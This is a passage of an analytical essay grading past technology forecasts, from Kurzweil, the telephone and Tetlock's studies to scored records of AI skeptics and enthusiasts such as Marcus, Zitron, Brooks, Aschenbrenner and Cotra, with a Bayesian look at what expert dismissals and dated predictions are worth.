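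Another mistake was to extend a growth rate without asking what produced it, as investors did with internet traffic. Luu found this mistake throughout the predictions of the futurists he graded. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. Luu puts the real increase at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and says much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

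Gains from catching up run out. If a tenth of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 75, life expectancy is 67.5 years. Saving all those babies adds 7.5 years, but it can only be done once, and it doesn't help a 75-year-old live to 76. Kurzweil could have found the problem by looking separately at old people's life expectancy, which was rising much more slowly.

He made a similar mistake about computers. He expected their performance to improve ever faster, partly because chips had recently been improving faster than the industry had planned. Until then, shrinking a transistor had also let it run faster without making the chip hotter, but engineers expected that benefit to end soon. Luu remembers hearing this discussed in undergraduate classes. Moore's ten-year forecast did well because he had checked what was driving the trend he was projecting.

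Enthusiasts also ignored what else people would have to buy or rebuild to benefit from a new technology. Electric motors took decades to change factories because the gains depended on new buildings and layouts. A forecaster in 1900 could have asked how long owners kept steam-powered mills before replacing them.

An invention sometimes increases demand for the thing it was expected to replace. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko points out that the number of horses in Britain kept growing until 1905, although both supporters and opponents of railways had expected them to replace the horse. Horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the station. For about two centuries, he adds, people have wrongly expected better communications to reduce travel.

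Hopes that one invention would settle social conflicts did especially badly. Prusak (2013) writes in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism* that many people in the early twentieth century believed the telephone would end war because kings and presidents could talk directly. John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, expected a world telephone system to join everyone in "one brotherhood" (reprinted by Elon University). Chanute had similar hopes for the aeroplane.

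They could have looked at what the telegraph had done. It already let governments exchange messages within hours, and in 1870 it helped start a war. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian leader, edited a telegram about his king's meeting with the French ambassador so that the message sounded insulting, then gave it to the press. France declared war within a week. The two governments had real conflicts of interest, and faster messages gave Bismarck another way to pursue his interests.

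The last problem is financial interest, which is more a source of bias than a mistake in reasoning. Pew Research Center (2005) notes that people who forecast a technology's consequences often hope to profit. Edison announced his electric light when he needed investors. Skeptics can also have a financial interest. Edison later attacked alternating current while his company sold direct current. The historian Jacob Ward found that planners in Britain's state telephone system used computer models to "invent" futures in which the system kept its monopoly.

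People with a financial interest in a technology can still be right about it, as Moore was when he predicted the progress of the chips his company sold. The practical test is whether people with nothing to gain accept the evidence. In September 1878 they had almost no evidence to examine for Edison's claims, because he had not shown anyone a practical lamp.

### Amara's law

The best-known rule about enthusiasts' mistakes is Amara's law, that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, says it is unclear when Amara first said it. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider had already quoted a similar "modern maxim" in 1965,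 which contrasted one year with five or ten.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives two reasons why the law might be true. Excited people forget the mundane obstacles that delay a technology and overlook how much its consequences compound. Suppose people expect use of an invention to grow by ten units a year, but use actually starts at one unit and doubles every year. After three years they expect 30 units and see 8. After six they expect 60 and see 64, and after ten they expect 100 and see 1,024.

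In the same example, Amara's law fails if use stops growing at 20 units, because the forecast of ten more every year then stays too high forever. This is roughly what happened with passenger airships, personal planes and supersonic airliners. People who quote the law are usually thinking of a technology that eventually succeeded, such as electricity or the internet.

The short-run half of Amara's law has exceptions too. Wells and Wilbur Wright both expected the aeroplane much later than it came. If early forecasts were generally too optimistic, events in a large sample should arrive later than predicted more often than earlier, but Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to err in one direction as the other. Their study is only an indirect test, because it covers the timing of events, while Amara's law is about the effects of technology. A direct test would need short- and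 long-range forecasts of the effects of a fair sample of technologies, including failures. It would also need to set dates for "short" and "long", because otherwise anyone whose forecast has failed can say that the long run hasn't arrived.

### What better forecasters did

The largest long-term study of expert forecasting is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism, who made predictions inside and outside their own fields. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Collins explains that the experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10. Ratings of 7, 2 and 1 therefore meant probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. Tetlock collected more than 82,000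 forecasts over almost 20 years.

Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, thinks the common summary of Tetlock's result, "experts are terrible forecasters", leaves out too much. Other people did even worse, and simple algorithms did better, including one that assumed recent trends would continue. Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that his main finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. Events they had called impossible or nearly so happened about 15% of the time. Forecasting 0% for every such event gives a Brier score of 0.15, and forecasting 15% would improve it only to about 0.13.

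Tetlock called narrow experts who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and eclectic ones who combine several ideas "foxes". Validea's *Forecasters are Usually Wrong, But Foxes Are Better At It* recounts that foxes forecast better, partly because they were less extreme. Hedgehogs did particularly badly on long-range questions in their own fields, where they knew enough to explain away any evidence against them. Even foxes were less accurate than good statistical models. The questions were about politics and economics, so the results may not carry over fully to technology.

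Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project competed in a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews what the better forecasters did. They tended to start from a base rate, adjust it for the particular case, and revise their forecasts often and in small steps. Teamwork and about an hour of training also helped. Most of the questions resolved within a year, though, so forecasters got feedback far sooner than Newcomb or Kurzweil could.

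Luu reached similar conclusions about technology forecasts from very different material. He says he had written 98% of his analysis before reading other people's, which makes the agreement more convincing. The worst forecasters he graded applied a few big ideas to every subject and knew little about the subjects themselves. Michio Kaku, for instance, gave great weight to whatever he thought of as "quantum", so he expected microprocessors, but not optical fibre, to be obsolete by 2020.

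A forecaster can also be right for a bad reason. Patrick Dixon correctly predicted that software would always have bugs, but he thought this was because programmers would be too busy rewriting it for new chips. Almost no bugs come from that. Grading only the claim gives Dixon full credit, even though his reasoning would be a poor guide to other predictions.

The people Luu found more accurate, such as Steve Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their field in detail and tended to learn from past mistakes. Because of how Luu picked them, this is weaker evidence that domain knowledge improves predictions than it seems. Bryan Caplan did well by betting against dramatic claims, which requires a sense of how rarely dramatic things happen but little technical knowledge.

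Learning from past mistakes can also go wrong. The physicist Gerard O'Neill studied earlier futurists more closely than the others on Luu's list did, and correctly noticed that they had underestimated how quickly spaceflight would develop. To correct for this, he predicted in 1981 that a fleet of 1990s spacecraft could carry several hundred million people a year, and that many space colonies would exist by about 2010. But he could not infer from the earlier error what a launch would cost in the 1990s.

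*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* offers a better way to use the past. Albright attributes the accuracy of the 1967 computing forecasts to trends in cost and capability that were already visible. He says these trends might last because cheaper computing lets more people experiment with it, and their improvements make it cheaper again.

### Forecasts of the telephone

*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, is a rare study of forecasts about one technology's social effects. Pool and his colleagues gathered predictions about the telephone made between 1876 and the Second World War and asked which had been good, and why.

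Elon University lists many predictions that the telephone would help democracy, spread people and businesses out of the cities, reduce loneliness, take business from the post, and increase crime while also helping the police. Some of these came true, but many are still hard to grade. The telephone helped people move to the suburbs, but it also made skyscrapers practical, since an office tower without telephones would have needed large numbers of messengers using its lifts. A forecast that cities would spread out was right about one effect but missed an opposite one. According to American Heritage, Pool thought that explaining the past was almost as hard as predicting the future.

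The best forecasts Pool found came largely from people who understood the technology and also had to work out who would pay for it. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company in London, describing wires that would run from houses and shops to a central office, where any two could be connected, and predicting lines between cities. His forecast was years ahead of practice and right in nearly every detail. The forecasts that the telephone would defeat crime came from journalists and reformers, not from telephone developers or the police.

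Even well-informed people misjudged what customers would want from the telephone, and many saw it as a way to broadcast. American Heritage describes a service that began in Hungary in 1893 and sent news, concerts and plays by telephone to more than 6,000 subscribers. People did want entertainment at home, but radio later provided it more cheaply.

Forecasters in a 1968 volume were also better at predicting machines than their effects. The historian Jill Lepore, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018), found that most of the machines they expected had been invented, but that most had had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that networks for pictures, text and remote computing would become almost as universal as the telephone, but admitted that he could not guess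 how they would affect the world. Lepore counts Pool among the more prescient contributors.

### How much expertise helps

Working closely on a technology did not guarantee accurate predictions about it. Wilbur Wright overestimated the wait for powered flight by a factor of about 25. Elisha Gray, who nearly beat Bell to the telephone patent, wrote in 1875 that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". Metcalfe had built networks for two decades when he wrongly predicted that the internet would collapse.

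Practitioners see every unsolved problem in their work, which can make a solution look further off than it is. Wilbur Wright, disappointed by his 1901 glider, could not have known that better measurements would fix much of the trouble within a year. Elisha Gray was a skilled electrician, but his customers were telegraph companies, which had no use for transmitting speech.

Expertise helped when the question matched what the expert knew. Chanute correctly diagnosed that the large machines of the 1890s lacked stability. Moore knew how chips failed, and Garwin's panel knew about sonic booms and fuel. On other questions, their records look ordinary. Chanute was wrong about commercial aviation, and in 1964 Moore misjudged two other engineers' forecasts for his own industry. The graded tables can't show how much expertise helps overall, because they contain almost no forecasts by non-experts on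 the same questions.

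## The scored records of AI skeptics and enthusiasts

Nobody has yet graded a fair sample of claims about AI from both skeptics and enthusiasts. Several people have each graded a single critic, essay or annual report, but they chose and judged the claims differently, so the hit rates aren't directly comparable. AI has also changed so fast that some verdicts from early 2026 already need rechecking.

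### Skeptics of language models

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has written a newsletter about the failings of AI since May 2022. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt (2026) had two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts and score them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on the claims that could be checked, and was most accurate when he pointed to a specific technical fault.

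In an online discussion copied by frontpage, Goldblatt reported that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things as fact, and contradicted 41% of 63 claims that AI was a financial bubble. He thought Marcus's weakest argument was that deep learning, the method behind these models, was "hitting a wall".

These percentages partly reflect how often Marcus repeated himself, since 120 claims about hallucination may amount to only a few distinct ones. Many of the other claims were too easy to be a meaningful test. One reader found that the claims marked as supported included one that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Nobody can check the individual verdicts, because Claude did the main scoring and stored no reasons or sources. Goldblatt agreed that this made the dataset "closer to a structured first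 draft than a final verdict".

Statements about what AI can't do also go out of date. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reviews two lists Marcus made of problems that language models got wrong. In January 2020 he published easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and took its errors as a sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. GPT-3 solved most of those problems. He then listed 15 that GPT-3 got wrong, and later models solved most of them. Both lists may have been accurate when he wrote them, but like Stoll on the internet, he judged a technology by faults that were already shrinking.

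In late 2024 Marcus wrote, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that he would "bet a lot" on returns from language models diminishing "now or very soon", though he wouldn't bet the whole species on it. That forecast now looks wrong. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours.

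His complaint about reliability has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered at least 96% correctly on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

Ed Zitron, a technology writer, is at least as prominent a skeptic and hedges much less. In 2024 he argued that generative AI was at or near its peak, and that the companies selling it would run out of money unless it improved a great deal. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) calls the second claim reasonable for its time. But AI did improve a great deal, and the cost of answers as good as GPT-4's fell about a thousandfold.

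In 2026, Luu graded Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. To avoid picking only the most embarrassing ones, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list, read the posts it linked to, and dropped claims that were unfalsifiable or bound to come true. He judged Zitron wrong on "roughly everything". The table gives the main cases he discusses, including the last one, which he left out of his scoring.

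| Zitron's claim | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI "cannot do much more than it is currently doing" (2024) | Rapid improvement since | Wrong |
| Hallucination rates will not improve (2024) | They did, partly because models now check their own work | Wrong |
| A shortage of new data will stop progress | Progress continued | Wrong |
| Meta is "dying" (2024) | Revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 | Wrong |
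| Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow (2024) | Revenue rose 15% and 17% in 2025 | Wrong |
| Google's Gemini cannot reach 500 million users by the end of the year | It reached 750 million | Wrong |
| The AI coding company Cursor has no realistic buyer | It sold for $60 billion | Wrong |
| OpenAI will collapse or raise much more money within 12–24 months | It raised much more money | Right, but almost certain in advance |

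Zitron's confidence worsens his score on these misses. He called the Gemini target "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land. If his remark meant a 1% chance, his Brier score for that forecast is 0.98, where 1 is the worst possible.

Luu says that long exposure to bad reasoning makes him sloppy and that his post almost certainly contains errors. One reader had already persuaded him that a prediction he thought was about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

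Zitron could still be right about a crash. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that spending on data centres had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. The telecom crash of 2000 ruined many investors while the internet kept growing, so an AI crash would support his claims about money but not his claims about what AI can do.

Ed Zitron's recent financial claims are hard to grade. In *Reality Check*, on his site Where's Your Ed At, he attacked an OpenAI forecast of more than $125 billion in revenue in 2029, which nobody can check for three years. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* quotes his estimate that language models, without the "insane financialization", are probably a $30 billion-a-year industry. OpenAI has reported revenue of $2 billion a month, and Zitron cites at least $2.3 billion a month for Anthropic in April 2026. At those rates, the two companies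 together take in more than $50 billion a year. He suspects both are lying, so the grade depends on whether one trusts their figures.

### Brooks, Musk and the driverless car

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and in a few he also gave a year by which it would happen. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

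Many readers in 2018 thought Brooks was very pessimistic, because company heads were promising much more. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Neither happened. According to Brooks, Tesla's robotaxis in mid-2026 still had a human driver on board or in a following car.

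Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people between 1950 and 2025, six of them by Musk. Keenable also published a version with one failure per person, in which the recent ones are mostly about cars, jobs, AI agents and human-level AI. Like the lists of wrong dismissals of the telephone, both lists are flawed because they contain only misses.

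In August 2026, Brooks (2026) graded seven more of his predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* before their dates arrived, and marked six correct. For example, he had said that 50 of America's 100 biggest cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. He had also said that electric cars would not make up 30% of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%.

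Brooks admits several mistakes, nearly all of them in the direction of expecting too much:

- He expected at least one major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and no city except perhaps Singapore has even considered it.
- He expected tourist flights to the edge of space to be running more than once a week by 2026, but both companies in the business have paused.
- He expected governments to fund the basic research needed for robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed.
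- He now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic".

He underestimated some things too. He correctly predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, but did not foresee that it would be language models. He also did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026.

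This is a good record, but the format of the predictions makes it look better than it is. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens too soon, so it counts as a success if the event never happens. A forecaster could get a perfect score by choosing very late dates. Only one of Brooks's 18 predictions about cars has a "by" date. It is about banning human drivers, and he thinks it is in "grave danger".

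Brooks also has a special grade, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but rely on hidden human help. He is right that Waymo relies on such help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog built up and cars blocked junctions. But he applies the standard unevenly. For the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count taxis that get remote help, which didn't change the result because Waymo was so far from 50. He also predicted that no driverless taxi would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo's passengers already choose where they want to go, so if taxis that get remote help count, this prediction has probably failed, yet he still lists it as open.

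### Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Two years later, an online scorecard reviewed eight of his main predictions and rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open, and two as too early to grade.

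| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models will outpace college graduates by 2025–26 | On track | High test scores, but weaker on real work |
| Effective compute will grow about tenfold a year | On track | Total plausible, but the sources of growth may differ |
| Investment will head toward trillions of dollars | On track | More than $3 trillion committed |
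| Open models will fade, leaving America a lasting lead | Wrong | The best is about three months behind |
| AGI by 2027 | Open | Still open |
| A government AGI project by 2027–28 | Open | A task force, but no such project |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Too early | Too early |
| Superintelligence in the 2030s | Too early | Too early |

A prediction can be "on track" and still fail, so "on track" is not a grade. The claim about college graduates comes due this month, and the evidence is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although they score very well on benchmarks.

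Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Aschenbrenner expected hardware and algorithms each to contribute about a threefold gain a year. Nathan Delisle audited this claim in June 2025 and found that the evidence roughly supported the pace, though individual models fell above or below the trend by up to a factor of three. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reported that better algorithms have dominated recent progress and that outsiders have overestimated how much computing power it used to train its models. Aschenbrenner may therefore have predicted the total gain correctly but underestimated the share that came from algorithms.

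His best prediction was about investment. By late October, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. But AI revenue was no more than about $60 billion a year, according to Jamie Harris's March 2026 audit, compared with the roughly $100 billion the essay had sketched.

The wrong prediction about open models, which anyone can download and run, matters most for the essay's argument. Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to guard their methods like state secrets so that America would keep its lead. Secrecy does much less to protect that lead if a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later. One critic of the scorecard correctly replied that the best models are still proprietary, but the scorecard's compiler had said in advance that the verdict would change only if open models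 trailed by more than about 18 months for two generations. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months.

### Experts, superforecasters and surveys

None of these people gave probabilities for most of their claims, so their records are weak evidence of calibration. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and the technologies that might affect them, between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the subject, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

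Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
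| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. But a single underestimate of the trend would explain all four misses.

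The same caution made the superforecasters more accurate than the experts about hydrogen and carbon removal. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Doubting new technology in general made forecasts more accurate for carbon capture but less accurate for AI, and the forecasters could not easily have known in 2022 where doubt would help. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

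For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers in 2016. The median respondent expected AI to write high-school essays by about 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so by the end of 2022. Respondents expected AI to beat the best students at the Putnam, a hard American mathematics competition, only around 2050. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and several systems got perfect scores in 2026. Respondents were too optimistic about robots, expecting one to fold laundry as well as shop staff by about 2022. This matches Brooks's experience that robots improve more slowly than software.

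In 2022, the researchers' median forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, that date was 2047. Neither date deserves much trust, because the forecast shifted by 13 years in one year.

The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). OpenAI published its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, a year later, so anyone who put that outcome decades away will score badly.

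The panel also forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the median answers from early 2026 as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026 the institute was reporting that AI had reached parity with superforecasters. That falls short of beating them, but it suggests that all three dates were too late.

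In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) disputes how much that parity means. Some ForecastBench questions show entrants the current prediction-market price, so they can easily get a decent score by copying it. Of 527 entrants, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after adjusting for the number of entrants. Without that adjustment, about 26 of the 527 would pass the usual one-in-twenty threshold by luck. Several superforecasters in the panel had also warned that, with enough attempts, some AI system would eventually beat the benchmark by chance.

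### One-year forecasts

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Through the 2026 edition, it had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

Of ten predictions made in 2025, the most recent year, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The score is 20% if partial hits count for nothing, 45% if they count as half and 70% if they count in full.

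The results by subject resemble the historical ones. The report's predictions made up to 2024 scored 75%, with half credit, on what AI companies would build and sell, but 38% each on investment and geopolitics. One of the worst misses was the skeptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

Several other misses were right about the direction of events but too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It was fair to count the prediction as a miss, since the authors had given it a one-year deadline, but scoring this way means their 48% understates how well they predicted the direction of events.

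Short-term forecasts with probabilities are more informative. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI could do by December. She gave each of five tasks an 80% chance and each of five harder ones a 20% chance. She reviewed the predictions on 13 August in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | 80% forecast | Status in August | 20% forecast | Status in August |
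|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not yet |
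| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra felt that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, but her probabilities look better calibrated than that suggests. With good calibration, about four of the five tasks she gave an 80% chance would be done by the end of the year, and about one of the five she gave a 20% chance. She will match that result, with a Brier score of 0.16, if the four-minute film is done by then, the birthday party is not, and the mathematics paper counts. Ten predictions are too few to prove much, but they are a fairer test of a forecaster than a hundred predictions without probabilities.

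The doubt about mathematics was whether AI could both find results and write them up. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a decades-old problem in computer science and said that the main ideas came entirely from AI. According to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), their part was to verify, simplify and clarify the solution. AI's mathematics is therefore good enough, and only its ability to write up results unaided is still in question.

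A good record on short-term forecasts, such as next year's benchmark results, is at most weak evidence of whom to believe about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on questions that resolved by 2025 had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### Self-grading and grading by AI

Brooks, Cotra and the State of AI Report all graded their own predictions. Self-grading can be generous, as Kurzweil's 86% shows, but these three make their grades easier to dispute. Brooks has never changed the wording of his 2018 predictions, and the State of AI Report gives a reason for every verdict.

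The choice of grading categories can also bias a result. Miessler (2026), in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, first used ten categories. After readers noticed that seven of them were versions of being right, he replaced all ten with five.

AI graders are cheap enough to score thousands of claims, but they disagree on the cases that need judgment. Cotra used two models, Fable and Sol. Fable rated it likely that AI had already organised a child's birthday party without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Fable also initially graded the four-minute film as done, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming.

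Luu had similar trouble with ChatGPT, which sometimes judged a prediction wrong when a fairer reading of Zitron's posts would not have. He caught this by going back to the posts. When Goldblatt published the 2,218 verdicts on Marcus, nobody had checked them against what Marcus wrote.

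## What the record implies for weighing claims about AI

Across all eight case histories, skeptics were right on 14 of 55 gradable claims and enthusiasts on 15 of 50. If partly right claims counted as right, both sides would score exactly 40%.

| Kind of claim | Skeptics right | Enthusiasts right |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 1 of 17 | 4 of 9 |
| Timing | 1 of 5 | 3 of 14 |
| Uptake (including Spanner on airships) | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
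| Effect | 5 of 13 | 1 of 7 |
| All | 14 of 55 | 15 of 50 |

These totals depend heavily on the choice of technologies. On the aeroplane, electric light, computer and internet alone, enthusiasts outscored skeptics on uptake by 44% to 25%. Adding eight uptake claims about technologies that disappointed their promoters made the two scores equal. The feasibility scores are even less representative, because engineers managed to build all eight technologies.

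The skeptics' lead on effects rests on only 20 claims. If both sides were equally accurate, luck would still give skeptics a lead at least that large about 28% of the time. This calculation assumes the claims are independent, but several came from the same report or column. The tally is a reason to judge the four kinds of claim separately, but readers can't use it to estimate the odds that a particular claim about AI is right.

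### What a dismissal is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what else one would need to know. Let p be the share of heavily promoted technologies that transform society, s the share of those successes that experts dismissed beforehand, and f the share of failures that they dismissed. Once an expert has dismissed a technology, its chance of success is

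ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of technologies succeed, and that experts dismiss 60% of those that succeed and 80% of those that fail. Of 100 technologies, experts dismiss 76, of which 12 succeed and 64 fail. A dismissal therefore lowers the chance of success only from 20% to about 16%. In this example it is more informative when experts don't dismiss a technology, because 8 of the remaining 24 succeed, or 33%.

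Lists of failed dismissals can inform only the 60%, the share of successful technologies that experts dismissed. Quoting Newcomb on flight and Preece on electric light shows that experts dismiss some successes, but estimating the share also requires counting the successes that no expert dismissed. The lists contain nothing about the 80%, the share of failed technologies that experts dismissed, which depends on machines and critics that are now forgotten. Without both figures, nobody can calculate how much evidence a dismissal provides.

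| Technologies that succeed | Successes that experts dismiss | Failures that experts dismiss | Chance of success after a dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 80% | 16% |
| 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% | 6% |
| 20% | 90% | 95% | 19% |
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 64% |

Experts' dismissals carry no information if they dismiss successes and failures equally often, and almost none if they dismiss nearly everything. A dismissal is strong evidence only when it comes from someone who rarely dismisses things that work. The last row uses a starting rate of 70%, the top of the 20–70% range consistent with The Economist's figures for hyped technologies. In that row, the starting rate matters far more than the expert's opinion.

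With the first row's numbers, each independent dismissal multiplies the odds of success by 60/80, or 0.75, so ten would reduce a 20% chance to about 1.4%. But ten skeptics who all rely on one argument, as many critics of the aeroplane relied on the scaling law, provide little more evidence than one.

### What a date is worth

The same calculation works for an enthusiast who says that a milestone will arrive by a certain year, but it helps to separate lateness from failure. Suppose, again for illustration, that of 100 such milestones, 20 arrive on time, 40 arrive late and 40 never arrive. Enthusiasts announce the early date for 90% of the 60 that arrive and for half of the 40 that never do.

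| Outcome | Milestones | Those with an announced date | Chance once someone announces a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 20 | 18 | 24% |
| Late | 40 | 36 | 49% |
| Never | 40 | 20 | 27% |

The announcement raises the chance that the milestone ever arrives from 60% to 73%, but raises the chance that it arrives on time only from 20% to 24%. On these assumptions, an enthusiast's predicted date is better evidence of whether something will happen than of when. Simon and Newell's predictions about chess and theorems came true, but later than they predicted.

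*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a good test of this. Its authors expect AI to take over AI research and then improve extremely fast. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement they later wrote with two of their main critics and published in Asterisk, records how their dates moved. When the scenario came out, three of its authors had median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can. By November 2025, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033.

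A well-calibrated forecaster's median should be about as likely to move earlier as later. Three forecasters moving theirs in the same direction could be a sign of a shared bias, although these three work together and may have reacted to the same news. When they checked their scenario against events, they found that progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that speed, something they expected in three years would take about four and a half.

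### The case that AI will spread like electricity

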